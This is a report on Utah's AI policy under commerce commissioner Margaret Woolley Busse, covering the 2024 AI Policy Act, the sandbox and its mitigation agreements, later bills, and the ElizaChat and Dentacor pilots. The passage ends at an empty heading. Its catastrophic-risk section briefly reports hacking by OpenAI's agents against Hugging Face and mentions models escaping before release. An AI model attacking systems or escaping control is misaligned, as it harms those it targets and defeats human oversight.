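# Margaret Woolley Busse and Utah's regulatory mitigation approach to AI policy

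## Busse, her department and Utah's 2024 AI law

Margaret Woolley Busse heads the Utah Department of Commerce, which licenses professionals, registers companies and enforces consumer protection law. Since 2024 her department has also housed the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office), which studies AI, recommends laws to the state legislature and runs a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under relaxed rules and close supervision. To enter the sandbox, a company negotiates a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract with the AI office and the relevant regulator that adjusts how named state rules apply to one AI product. In exchange, the company accepts limits on the test, reports on it and submits to audits. Busse is a leading public advocate of this approach, which Utah has applied to medicine since January 2026. The legal basis is the Artificial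 Intelligence Policy Act, which the legislature passed in 2024 as Senate Bill 149.

### Busse's career and title

Governor Spencer Cox appointed Busse in January 2021. Her earlier career was outside the technology industry. The biography on the Pro-Human AI Initiative's *Pro-Human AI Task Force* page lists a fellowship at the US Treasury, strategy consulting at the Bridgespan Group, several years at Harvard Business School's Social Enterprise Initiative and some teaching at Brigham Young University. She told the magazine Utah Business that AI policy came to her "at a moment in time when I had no additional capacity" and that she grew up in a household where regulation was "a four-letter word".

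The Utah Governor's Office biography *Margaret Busse* calls her the state's "chief business regulator" and credits her with lower regulatory fees, fewer barriers to professional licences and shorter routes to a licence for people who trained abroad. She worked with legislators to set up an Office of Professional Licensure Review, which examines the state's licensing rules one profession at a time to find requirements to drop or soften. Its first review covered mental health care and led to a law that created alternative routes into the profession and new, lower-level licences. Her official Pro-Human AI Initiative biography predicts that this law will "vastly increase" the behavioural health workforce.

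Busse has taken a stricter approach to social media companies. She helped write Utah's legislation on minors' use of the platforms, her department drafted the rules on age verification and parental consent, and under Cox she has pursued litigation against TikTok, Meta and Snap. Her record shows that she is not simply a deregulator, and she draws on the conflict with social media companies when she argues about AI.

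Busse was the department's executive director until 6 May 2026, when the Utah State Legislature's *Executive Branch Agency Amendments* (2026) changed her title to commissioner. The law gave the same title to twelve other appointees of the governor and left the duties, pay and authority of all thirteen unchanged. The AI statute still uses "executive director" for her post.

### Why AI policy went to the Department of Commerce

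The Utah Department of Commerce is mostly a licensing and enforcement body. According to its *About the Department of Commerce*, it issues almost 300,000 licences and has divisions for professional licensing, consumer protection, securities, real estate, public utilities and company registration. Two of these matter for AI. The Division of Consumer Protection polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The Division of Professional Licensing issues licences in about 60 categories, including those for doctors and nurses, and investigates breaches of the licensing laws.

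Generative AI, meaning software that produces new text, sound or images, raises both consumer protection and licensing problems. A chatbot can mislead a customer, and it can also do something that looks like the work of a licensed professional, in which case somebody has to decide whether it needs a licence. When the state launched the AI office in July 2024, Busse asked, "What kinds of activities conducted by chatbots must be licensed?" (TechBuzz News, 2024). Her department already licensed mental health therapists and had just finished rewriting the rules for them, so it would have faced that question even if the legislature had not given it an AI office.

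### How the Act came about

The Act began with a task force that Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss convened in June 2023. It brought together legislative leaders, AI entrepreneurs, academic researchers and members of the executive branch, including Busse. In 2024 Cullimore was the Senate's majority assistant whip and Moss was the House majority leader, according to ALEC's *Communications and Technology*. ALEC, an association of mostly conservative state legislators, later praised the pair for avoiding what it called the "excessive regulations" of other states.

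The task force settled on three goals, TechBuzz News reported: foster innovation, protect citizens, and observe and learn. The third is unusual, because many legislatures want innovation and protection, but Utah's group also wanted a permanent part of government to find out what AI was doing. At the launch, Cox explained that Utah's legislature meets for 45 days a year, which he thought was too little time for a technology that moves this fast.

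The public discussion before the bill was narrower. Legislators told FOX 13 News to expect bills on data privacy and consumer protection, and Cullimore wanted people to be able to tell AI-generated material from authentic material. Busse said she worried that widespread fakes could make people distrust everything and slow the economy. The Act's disclosure rules address that concern more directly than the sandbox does.

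Utah Business writes that Busse "spearheaded" the state's efforts to draft AI rules, while the formal record lists only the bill's two sponsors. Both accounts can be true, since agencies often help write the bills they will administer. The Utah State Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), the official bill history, shows no votes against the bill at any recorded stage, including in committee. The Senate passed it 26 to 0 on 13 February 2024, with three members absent, and the House passed it 73 to 0 on 28 February, with two absent. Cox signed it on 13 March, less than seven weeks after the text became public.

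The Act took effect on 1 May 2024. The day before, the department announced that Zachary Boyd, a BYU mathematician whose research group works on machine learning and models of social systems, would direct the AI office (TechBuzz News, 2024). The office launched publicly on 8 July. At the launch, Boyd said that one of its main functions would be a "Learning Laboratory", with generative AI in mental health care as its first topic (KUER, *Utah’s new Office of Artificial Intelligence will first focus on mental health*, 2024). The first company to apply for regulatory relief, ElizaChat, was building a mental health chatbot for young people.

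### What the Act contains

The Utah State Legislature's enrolled bill, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), has five main parts. Two apply to businesses in general, and three set up the administrative structure within the Department of Commerce.

Under the first part, a business that breaks a law enforced by the Division of Consumer Protection cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. If a shop's chatbot announces a closing-down sale that does not exist, the shop cannot plead that the software made it up. This change is smaller than it may look, because Utah's consumer law treats advertising a false closing-down sale as deceptive when a supplier does it "knowingly or intentionally", and the legislators did not settle how that test applies to a sentence that nobody at the company wrote or expected. Under a companion clause in the criminal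 code, a person who commits an offence with the aid of generative AI, or intentionally prompts it to commit one, can be guilty of that offence.

The second part deals with disclosure. In its original form it had two levels:

- Anyone who used generative AI to deal with a person, in a matter under the division's consumer laws, had to disclose clearly that it was AI and not a human, if the person asked.
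- A provider in a licensed or state-certified occupation had to disclose it without being asked, aloud at the start of a conversation or in writing before a written exchange.

The division could fine a violator up to $2,500 per violation. It could also go to court, where a judge could impose a fine of the same size, order the violator to give up the money it had made, and give that money to the people it had injured. Disobeying an order carried a penalty of up to $5,000 each time.

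The Utah State Legislature specified that the disclosure section does not allow anyone to provide licensed services through generative AI without meeting the occupation's requirements. A company whose AI does a doctor's work therefore needs some other permission, even if it tells patients that it is using AI.

The remaining three parts are the AI office, its learning laboratory and the agreements. The learning laboratory is a research programme in which the AI office chooses topics for a "learning agenda", consults agencies, companies and universities about them, and turns what it learns into proposals for the legislature, to which it must report every year before 30 November. The agreements grant the permission that the disclosure section withholds. At the launch, according to KSL's *'Trust in technology'*, Boyd described the typical applicant as someone with an innovative idea that "may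 be illegal because of laws that were written 50 years ago", or whose legal position is unclear. The state and the company then arrange a temporary trial, and the state collects data from it to write a permanent rule.

In the 2024 design these last two parts depended on each other, because only a company that the AI office had accepted into the learning laboratory could apply for relief. The legislature intended relief to produce evidence for the state, so it is fair to judge the programme by that standard. An agreement that helps a company but teaches the state nothing is only half successful.

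### What Senate Bill 226 changed

A year later the Utah State Legislature narrowed the disclosure duties through Senate Bill 226, *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), which took effect on 7 May 2025. The law firm Davis Polk described the change the same way in a client note, *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025).

A business now has to answer truthfully about its AI only when a consumer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether they are dealing with a human. Licensed professionals have to volunteer the information only in "high-risk" interactions, where the AI collects sensitive data, such as health, financial or biometric data, or gives personalised advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. The definition of generative AI, which in 2024 included systems that interact with a person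 by text, audio or visual means, now covers only those designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer.

The bill also created a safe harbour. The state cannot bring an enforcement action over the disclosure rules if the AI itself clearly says that it is AI, at the outset and throughout the interaction. The bill did not change the fines or the rule that blaming AI is no defence.

The narrowing makes little difference for medicine. The list of high-risk interactions includes medical advice, mental health advice and the collection of health data, so a doctor who has a patient use a conversational AI system for any of these must still tell the patient first. Businesses with routine uses gained most, such as a licensed firm whose chatbot only books appointments and takes no sensitive details.

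### When the Act expires

The Act is set to expire on 1 July 2027, though many older summaries give the wrong date. The 2024 bill set the expiry for 1 May 2025, one year after the Act took effect. In the 2025 session, the legislature moved it to the current date in Senate Bill 226 and again in a separate bill, the Utah State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025). The current date appears in the Utah State Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025), a section of the Utah Code separate from the Act. House Bill 320, the Utah State Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), rewrote much of the Act, effective 6 May 2026, but did not change the expiry date.

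Legislative staff confirmed in April 2026 that the Act is due to expire. Their list of expiring laws, the Utah State Legislature's *2026 Interim Sunset Reviews* (2026), places it among the provisions that no committee has to review before they lapse. The Act will end on 1 July 2027 unless the legislature acts in its 2027 session.

The AI office, the learning laboratory and the power to make agreements would end. The Utah Code uses the name "Artificial Intelligence Policy Act" only for the chapter that contains these three (chapter 70 in the 2024 bill, chapter 72 now). The disclosure duties and the rule about blame have always been elsewhere in the code, since 2025 in chapter 75. They have no expiry date, although chapter 75 uses a definition of AI technology from the chapter that would expire. An agreement with a company can initially run for up to 12 months, so one that the office signs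 in autumn 2026 could outlast the law that authorises it, and the Act has no clause for that case.

### Who holds which power

Busse, Boyd, Cox and the legislators have distinct legal powers, but they often appear together and use much the same phrases, so it is easy to credit one of them with another's decision.

The legislature writes the law, and only it can extend the Act. The AI office sends its annual report to the legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee. The governor signs or vetoes bills and, with the Senate's consent, appoints the commissioner who heads the Department of Commerce. Under the statute reproduced in Utah LexGraph's *Department of Commerce*, the commissioner serves at the governor's pleasure, so Cox can dismiss Busse at any time.

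Busse supervises the department. She appoints the director of the AI office and, with the governor's approval, the division heads. Under the current text of the Utah State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the AI office, not Busse personally, grants regulatory relief together with the head of the agency whose rules are at stake. Boyd still directs the office while on long-term leave from BYU, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Meet the Staff*.

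A regulator that dislikes a proposal can block it by refusing to give the second signature. This check is weaker in medicine, because the Division of Professional Licensing co-signs the medical agreements and its director, like Boyd, answers to Busse. Both government signatures therefore come from inside a department whose head campaigns for the programme. This does not make the agreements improper, but state medical regulators who have doubts have no separate agency through which to raise them.

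At a hearing in September 2026, Boyd told the interim committee that his office did not recommend an "extinction threat plan" for the state, according to KSL's *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?* He suggested that lawmakers could instead consider protecting whistleblowers and requiring AI companies to report their systems' capabilities. Representative Ken Ivory asked why he was not more worried, and Senator Dan McCay doubted that government would make things better. That same week, Cox wrote to Congress asking for federal action. Boyd could advise lawmakers, but any state bill had to wait for the session that opens in January 2027.

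Some of the people have since changed jobs, which adds to the confusion. Moss left the legislature and has led the governor's economic development office since May 2025. He and Busse now co-chair the task force of the Pro-Human AI Initiative, a wider state effort on AI in work, schools, research and government. Cullimore, now Senate majority leader, is a member. The Department of Government Operations, not Busse's department, leads on the state government's own use of AI under an executive order Cox signed in October 2026 (Huntsman, 2026, *Cox Signs Order To Establish “Pro-Human” AI Framework*).

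## What Busse says about innovation, trust and regulation

Busse has set out her views on AI policy in an op-ed, interviews and panels, mostly between June 2025 and April 2026. She argues that a state can encourage AI and protect people from it at the same time, that governments acted too late on social media, and that AI will face a backlash if the public does not trust it. She wants Utah to regulate how AI products affect people rather than how companies build them, and wants the federal government to let states do the same.

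### Innovation and safety

Busse's fullest statement on these subjects is *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence*, an op-ed she wrote with Governor Cox and published on 12 June 2025. "We don't have to choose between innovation and safety," they wrote (Cox and Busse, 2025). They warned that "premature or overly broad regulation can choke off promising innovation" and said that Utah wanted to regulate AI better, not more.

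The argument depends on the mitigation agreements, which are meant to let the company launch and give the state evidence. They gave ElizaChat as an example but reported no results from it. They also pointed to Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, which grew out of the learning laboratory's first report and passed unanimously.

This shows that innovation and safety can conflict less than people assume, though they still conflict. A reporting duty or a cap on the number of users protects people and also slows the company down. Utah still makes trade-offs, but it negotiates them with the company, one product at a time.

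### Social media and business models

Cox and Busse argued that early inaction on social media caused lasting harm. They said "delayed, fragmented policymaking" led to invasive data collection and opaque algorithms that contributed to mental health problems, especially among young people.

Busse extended the point to AI in an interview during the 2026 legislative session. According to the corrected version of KSL's *The trust factor* (an earlier version misquoted her), she thinks AI companies are again doing what "made social media bad", making money from the data they gather about people. She added, "We decided we weren't going to let that happen again." Some months earlier, she had said at a University of Utah symposium that society can choose different business models, as KSL reported in *Utah aims to be at forefront of AI technology*.

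If the harm comes from how a company earns its money, the state can restrict data sales and targeted advertising without restricting the technology itself. That helps explain how Busse can pursue TikTok and Meta in court while inviting AI start-ups into a sandbox. But she also worries about harms that don't depend on selling data or advertising. A companion chatbot funded by subscriptions could still encourage a teenager to self-harm.

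### Trust

In the same KSL interview, Busse said AI faces a "political crisis" because "anxiety has actually overcome excitement in terms of how Americans view AI". Without trust, she said, "there's going to be a massive backlash". On this view, regulation serves the industry as well as the public, because a frightened public will demand much harsher rules later.

Public opinion in Utah gives her some support. The Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank, found that 47% of the state's voters wanted "heavy" regulation of AI businesses and another 40% wanted "some", according to Deseret News' *Trump White House pressures Utah lawmakers to back off AI transparency law* (2026). In the same survey, though, 80% said that monitoring a child's use of AI was primarily the parents' job, and only 3% said it was the state government's. The survey is evidence that voters want rules, but not that rules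 would make them trust AI, as Busse's argument requires.

### Regulating effects and not design

In the op-ed, Cox and Busse wrote that the AI office should address the technology's effects on people and avoid "mandates on how AI systems are created and developed". Busse made the same distinction at a Sutherland Institute panel on 3 March 2026. Deseret News paraphrased her as saying that the state's role is to regulate how companies deploy AI, to protect consumers, and not how they develop the underlying technology.

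Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore has explained the reasoning more fully than Busse has. In KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?*, he called for a "super light touch" on development to encourage entrepreneurs. Republican leaders also feared that rules on development could push companies to countries with laxer laws, according to Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026).

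Busse also said on the panel that the state regards AI algorithms as product features that it ought to regulate, not as protected free speech. This matters legally because critics of chatbot rules say the rules restrict speech. But a rule about a product's features is often a rule about its design, so the line between deployment and development is less clear than she suggests.

### Room for the states

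In June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 24 June, in KSL NewsRadio's *As federal government seeks AI moratorium, Utah offers alternative model* (2025), Busse argued that government usually struggles to catch up with technology. She said Utah had built a way to "observe and learn" while encouraging innovation and protecting the public. "That's the model we think should be adopted nationally," she said, adding that many states had already copied the legislation. A week later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

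President Trump revived the idea by executive order in December 2025. He told reporters that companies could not build if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states" (KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation*). The order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court but called for any federal legislation to leave state child safety rules alone (Cabrera, 2025, *What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations*).

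There is a serious case for one national rule, because AI products cross state borders and a small company can't afford fifty sets of lawyers. Busse replies that the country should adopt Utah's model, but this answers the case only partly. If every state opened its own AI office and negotiated its own exemptions, companies would face different terms in each state, even though the procedure would be familiar. She and Cox had themselves blamed "fragmented" policymaking for the harms of social media.

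In October 2025, at a symposium described in KSL's *FTC commissioner talks data privacy at Utah Consumer Protection Symposium*, Busse asked for federal legislation on data privacy and data ownership. She seems to object to a ban on state rules that puts nothing in their place, rather than to federal law in general.

### Whether to act early or wait

Busse reconciles the urgency of the social media lesson with the warning about premature regulation by arguing that the state should study AI before legislating. It should set up its AI office and start collecting evidence early, then pass narrow rules once it knows where the harm is. On this reading, the mistake with social media was that nobody in government watched it closely, and a sweeping early law would not have fixed that.

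Some opponents of state regulation reject the social media lesson. *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, treats "we need to get ahead of this thing" as an admission of past failure that now drives states to rush. It also criticizes the quality of the more than 1,000 AI bills legislators had proposed that year. Busse can fairly answer that Utah's method is meant to prevent hasty bills.

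A harder problem for Busse is that the firms whose business models worry her most have little reason to apply to the sandbox. Companies apply because a law blocks something they want to do, and a chatbot company that profits from its users' data needs no exemption as long as the practice is legal. The learning laboratory can still study these firms from outside and recommend a law, but the legislature has to pass it. In 2026 the legislature passed one of the two bills that came out of this work and rejected the other.

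### The Pro-Human AI Initiative and its two bills

Cox announced the Pro-Human AI Initiative in December 2025, and on 25 February 2026 the state named the task force that Busse and Moss lead. It has two core values, according to Utah Policy's *Utah announces Pro-Human AI Task Force members*. AI must be "human-guided", so that people stay in control of the tools that shape their lives, and "human-enhancing", so that it expands people's abilities rather than diminishing them. Busse said at the announcement, "We cannot afford to wait for the future to happen to us." The work covers academic research, industry, education, public protection, state government and the workforce.

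Those values are too broad to settle many disputes. The two bills that KSL linked to the initiative show more clearly what Busse and her colleagues want in practice.

House Bill 276, on deepfakes, became law. Cox signed it on 24 March 2026, according to Utah Governor's Office's *Gov. Cox signs 47 bills in the 2026 General Legislative Session* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enrolled text, Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026), has these main rules:

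- A service that generates intimate images of a recognisable person must first get that person's consent, and must keep a record of it for at least seven years.
- A platform must remove a fake intimate image within 48 hours of a valid notice and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.
- Large platforms must detect, disclose and preserve provenance data, which records where an image came from and how somebody altered it. Covered AI providers must put disclosures in the content their systems generate.

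Victims can sue, but a generation service is not liable if it has published a policy against such images, maintained reasonable safeguards and a consent system, and acted promptly on complaints. A plaintiff must plead specific facts showing that the service does not meet these conditions. If the plaintiff fails twice, the court must dismiss the case for good and award the service its legal costs for the second attempt.

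In Utah Public Radio's *Utah targets explicit deepfake images with new takedown law* (2026), Busse supported the law. She said that people recognise many deepfakes as unrealistic, but when they can't tell, they need a way to find out whether somebody has used AI to alter the image. May Kennedy of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the bill was vague and that small companies would avoid Utah while large ones absorbed the cost. Scott Stornetta, who runs an identity verification company in Provo, replied that Utah's legal framework was part of why he had put his headquarters there.

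House Bill 438, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, would have regulated chatbots that simulate friendship or romance, but it failed. Its sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, drew on recommendations from the AI office. The last version would have required operators to block content that encourages suicide or self-harm and to refer users in distress to crisis services. Operators would also have had to remind minors every three hours that they were talking to an AI, down from every hour in an earlier version. The bill would have restricted targeted advertising to minors and banned the sale of their personal data without parental consent.

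The House passed HB 438 by a vote of 68 to 1 on 20 February, but the Senate rejected it 12 to 15 on 5 March, according to the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker. This was a substantial loss for Busse's programme, because the bill applied her argument about business models to companion chatbots more directly than anything else in the session.

### House Bill 286 and the White House

Fiefia's other bill, House Bill 286, was separate from the initiative and applied to developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced AI systems. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required these developers to publish public safety and child protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments, and to report safety incidents to the AI office. It would also have protected whistleblowers and set penalties of $1 million for a first violation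 and $3 million for later ones.

A House committee backed HB 286 unanimously. Then, on 12 February 2026, the White House told Utah's leaders in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" (White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026)). House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote (Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026)). Federal pressure was probably not the only cause. Cullimore had raised his own objections in January, and House Speaker Mike Schultz said the bill "went well beyond protecting kids".

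The Sutherland panel on 3 March discussed whether the state should consider policies like HB 286. Busse's remark there about deployment and development matched Cullimore's objection to the bill, but in the Deseret News account she neither endorsed nor opposed it, so that account is not enough to count her as an opponent.

It is also doubtful that HB 286 crossed her line. Fiefia told the committee that his bill would not touch development or micromanage algorithms. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, made the same defence. The bill would have made developers describe how they manage risk, and left model design to them. HB 276, which Busse supported, arguably intrudes further on design, since it requires AI providers to build disclosures into what their products generate. A clearer difference is that HB 276 deals with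 injuries that people in Utah already suffer, while much of HB 286 dealt with dangers that might arise from the most advanced models.

### Catastrophic risk

Busse has said little about those dangers. The closest she seems to have come is in the 2025 op-ed, where she and Cox listed "existential concerns" among the things that had drawn policymakers' attention. They called the instinct to act understandable but warned of overreach. They did not say how likely they thought a catastrophe was or who should prevent one.

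The more recent statements from Utah's government come from Boyd and Cox. At the 15 September 2026 hearing where he advised against an extinction threat plan, Boyd told lawmakers that it was "not unreasonable" to think that AI far more capable than humans would be dangerous. He said that AI had not yet reached that level and that nobody knew what to do so far ahead. KSL reported that he favoured transparency because the recent hacking incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the machine learning platform Hugging Face, had involved models that were not available to the public.

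The day before, Cox had asked Congress for a national framework for the development of frontier AI. KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety* reported that he wanted mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent evaluations of the most advanced models. He said he was not asking for a moratorium. Incident reports and whistleblower protection were also in HB 286, which Utah's legislature had failed to pass six months earlier. The two positions would be compatible if Congress regulated development and the states regulated deployment, and Busse's description of "the state's role" would fit that division. But Boyd had suggested similar measures to Utah's own lawmakers.

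Boyd's point about unreleased models is the best argument for putting duties on developers. A rule on deployment does not cover a model that causes damage inside a laboratory or escapes before anyone sells it. Nor can a state use a small supervised trial to learn about a catastrophe before it legislates. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked for binding safety standards set by government and mandatory independent audits. They wanted these to be a federal minimum that states could exceed.

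Busse does not appear to have answered that argument. Her March remark implies that the state should leave AI development to others, and in September the Senate was still working on a federal framework.

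## How a regulatory mitigation agreement works

A regulatory mitigation agreement changes how state rules apply to the company that signs it, but the rules stay the same for everyone else. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only the legislature, or the responsible agency through its own rulemaking, can change the rules themselves.

### What an agreement can relax

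The Utah State Legislature now defines an agreement as one that lets a company use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with" that use. The agreement must also set terms for a cure period, reduce civil fines, or impose other conditions suited to the product. In practice, relief can take several forms:

- A cure period leaves the rule in force but gives the company time, such as 30 days, to correct a violation before the state penalises it.
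- A reduction or cap on fines also leaves the rule in force, and limits what a violation can cost.
- Restitution terms settle when the company has to compensate users. House Bill 320 removed them from the definition in 2026, though the clause on other conditions probably still allows them.
- Setting a rule aside lets the company do, for a limited time, something the rule would otherwise forbid.

Setting a rule aside is the strongest of these, but the 2024 definition did not mention it. The Utah State Legislature's marked-up text of House Bill 320 shows that the definition listed restitution, cure periods, reduced fines and "other terms tailored to identified issues". An agreement that set a rule aside before May 2026 therefore relied on vaguer wording than one signed today.

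Officials describe the relief more loosely than the Act does. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* offers companies "regulatory exemptions", a term that does not appear in the Act. "Waive" has better support, because the Act keeps a company subject to every requirement "not expressly waived or modified". Boyd said in Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director* that his office can "temporarily relax laws". In January 2026 his team described the agreements as "limited carve-outs from enforcement", according to the *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026) of the Utah Supreme Court's Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform.

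These phrases don't all mean the same thing. An exemption makes the conduct lawful, while a carve-out from enforcement may only be the regulator's promise not to punish it. The difference could matter in a lawsuit, where an injured patient might argue that the company still broke the rule.

An agreement affects only the state rules it names. Utah cannot relax federal law, so federal health privacy rules and the Food and Drug Administration's authority over medical products continue to apply. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says its agreements affect only state administrative enforcement. Criminal law still applies, and patients can still sue for malpractice or other harm. The office's contracts also bar companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm in their user terms. The Act does not specifically preserve private lawsuits, so patients rely on its general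 clause and on what the office writes into each contract. The Act also disclaims state responsibility for any losses, so patients cannot expect the state to pay.

House Bill 320 also created the joint interpretation agreement, for companies that are unsure what an existing rule allows. The company, the AI office and the regulator agree on how the rule applies to a product, without relaxing it. A company whose app talks to people about stress could ask where ordinary support ends and licensed therapy begins. The same eligibility tests and time limits apply, so the agreed reading expires even if the law has not changed. The Act does not make that reading binding on a court.

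### From proposal to signature

The AI office's published procedure, written for healthcare products, has eight steps. It begins with an informal conversation, which either side can start. The company explains what its product does, who would use it and which Utah rule is an obstacle. It then submits a proposal of 2 to 10 pages. Using a rubric, the office scores the proposal on the company's record, the evidence that the product is feasible, the relief requested and the outline of the pilot. If the proposal passes, the two sides meet and the office brings in the relevant agencies.

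The applicant next submits an extended proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more that fully describes the product and its risks. The office reads it first, then sends it to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience. Medical proposals also go to a working group of the Medical Licensing Board, the board of physicians and physician assistants that advises the department. Most applicants revise their proposals several times. The office says that third-party evaluators it has approved will also vet new proposals.

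The company then provides a demonstration or, preferably, a test version of the product. Staff red-team it, which means they try to make it fail. A company with a generative AI product must hand over the test cases from its own red-teaming. It also submits its customer agreement, privacy policy and insurance policy.

To qualify under the Act, the company must show that:

- it has the expertise to develop, implement and use the technology responsibly, or to supervise its use
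- it has enough money to meet its obligations during the test
- the product offers potential substantial benefits to consumers that may outweigh the risks of relaxed enforcement
- it has an effective plan to monitor and minimise those risks
- the scale, scope and length of the test are suitably limited, based on risk assessments.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* gives a stricter version of the third test than the Act does, in which likely benefits must "outweigh the risks". The Act requires only potential benefits that may outweigh them. The Act's lower standard is defensible, since a product with proven benefits would hardly need an experiment, but it leaves more of the protection to the negotiated safeguards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also does not expect a satisfactory answer to every question in its rubric, and generally accepts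 a concrete commitment to add a safeguard later.

In the last step, the two sides negotiate the contract. Under the Act, it must specify limits on the scope of use, the safeguards, the relief granted, any required disclosures to consumers, and the reporting needed for audits. The main body contains the general terms, Schedule A sets out the relief, and Schedule B is the extended proposal with confidential material removed. Once the head of the relevant agency has also signed, the AI office publishes the agreement and both schedules on its website.

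### Reports, extensions and endings

Once the product is in use, the company sends the AI office monthly data on performance, safety and adverse events, and the two meet to discuss it. Quarterly reports add interpretation and lessons learned. With each quarterly report, the office expects a public report or announcement that compares how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI with how often humans disagree with each other. A 5% disagreement rate means little unless readers know how often two doctors would disagree about the same cases.

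The Act also requires the AI office to audit each product regularly, but it does not specify how often or require the office to publish the audits. The Act does not require the public report either, which is only an expectation of the office.

An initial agreement can last no more than 12 months. By the end of the eleventh month, the company submits an annual report, in which it can ask for an extension, a change in the law, or both. It must request an extension at least 30 days before the current period ends, and the office must decide before the period ends. The office can grant two extensions of 12 months each, for a maximum of three years. Under the Utah Admin. Code's *Regulatory Mitigation* (2024), it may consider whether the company's participation helped the learning laboratory and whether the state would learn more from an extension, so a commercially successful pilot could be denied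 one.

The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. If a company breaks the law or the agreement, the office can remove it immediately, and the usual penalties apply. When an agreement ends or lapses, so does the relief. Even after a successful pilot, the company must follow the ordinary rule again unless the legislature or the agency acts within the three years. The Act's expiry in July 2027 could cut that period short.

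### What House Bill 320 changed

House Bill 320 met little resistance. The House passed it 69 to 0 and the Senate 28 to 0, according to the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker, and the governor signed it on 18 March 2026. It changed the agreements in these ways:

| | 2024 Act | Since 6 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Company first joins the learning laboratory | Company applies directly for an agreement |
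| Types of agreement | Regulatory mitigation | Regulatory mitigation or joint interpretation |
| Government partners | State agencies | Also courts, public schools and universities, and local governments |
| Required terms | Scope limits, safeguards and relief | Also consumer disclosures and reporting for audits |
| Extensions | One, for 24 months in total | Two, for 36 months in total |

Some of the changes loosened the programme. The 2024 Act required limits on scope "including" the number and types of users and the geographic area, whereas an agreement now "may include" them. The legislature also deleted the AI office's duties to work with participants to set benchmarks and assess outcomes, and to make rules on participants' data use and cybersecurity. The office can still put all of these into a contract. It says that it and the regulator must approve a company's benchmarks before anyone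 signs, but a later director could legally ask for less.

Another amendment changed one purpose of the learning laboratory from encouraging AI "development" to encouraging "responsible deployment", which fits Busse's distinction between development and deployment.

### ElizaChat and Dentacor

The first agreement granted the milder kind of relief. ElizaChat, a Utah company, was building an app that schools could offer teenagers for discussing relationships, emotions and personal goals. A conversation about sadness or family conflict could legally count as mental health therapy, which requires a state licence, and the company could not reliably predict when a student would take the conversation in that direction.

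The agreement, announced on 2 December 2024, gave ElizaChat 30 days to correct instances in which its app strayed into therapy, according to TechBuzz News (2024). The company also had to connect those users with licensed therapists and provide support to limit any effects. The agreement did not license the app as a therapist. ElizaChat needed a safety protocol for referring severe cases to trusted adults and remained subject to consumer protection law. In the announcement, Busse said that "establishing regulatory guardrails and providing certainty" would advance the technology while ensuring responsible development.

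A 30-day cure period suits this kind of risk fairly well, because the company can change the software once it sees a bad conversation. It helps the student who has already had that conversation less, so the duties to escalate and refer matter more than the cure period.

ElizaChat was to start with trusted testers, including staff of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and add users gradually. The office's *ElizaChat* page describes a phased rollout in participating school districts, with parental consent, limits on topics and clear disclosure that the app is AI. The pilot was meant to test how well the app identifies mental health risks and how reliably it escalates them.

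The AI office does not appear to have published any results on either question. In 2025 Boyd said that ElizaChat was sharing data and that his office had learned from it. In January 2026 his team told the Supreme Court committee that reporting had focused on how well the guardrails worked and where they needed adjustment. Outsiders cannot tell how many students used the app, how often it strayed into therapy or whether it missed anyone in danger. They also cannot tell from the office's page on the pilot whether it continued beyond its first 12 months.

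Dentacor's agreement, which Government Technology dates to May 2025, gives the company more freedom. Dentacor sends dental hygienists to shelters, recovery programmes and transitional housing, where supervision requirements can limit how many patients they see. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Dentacor* page, hygienists in the 12-month pilot may diagnose specific conditions with the help of AI that reads X-rays. The hygienist and the AI must both confirm a diagnosis, and any disagreement goes to a dentist. The patient must consent, the agreement allows only a limited set of procedures, and Dentacor reports monthly.

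Sending disagreements to a dentist is sensible, provided that the AI and the hygienist make different mistakes. If the AI's reading sways the hygienist, they may agree on a wrong diagnosis, and the case would not go to a dentist. A pilot could measure how often this happens by having a dentist check a sample of the agreed cases. The office's page does not mention such a check and gives no results.

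### The mental health study and House Bill 452

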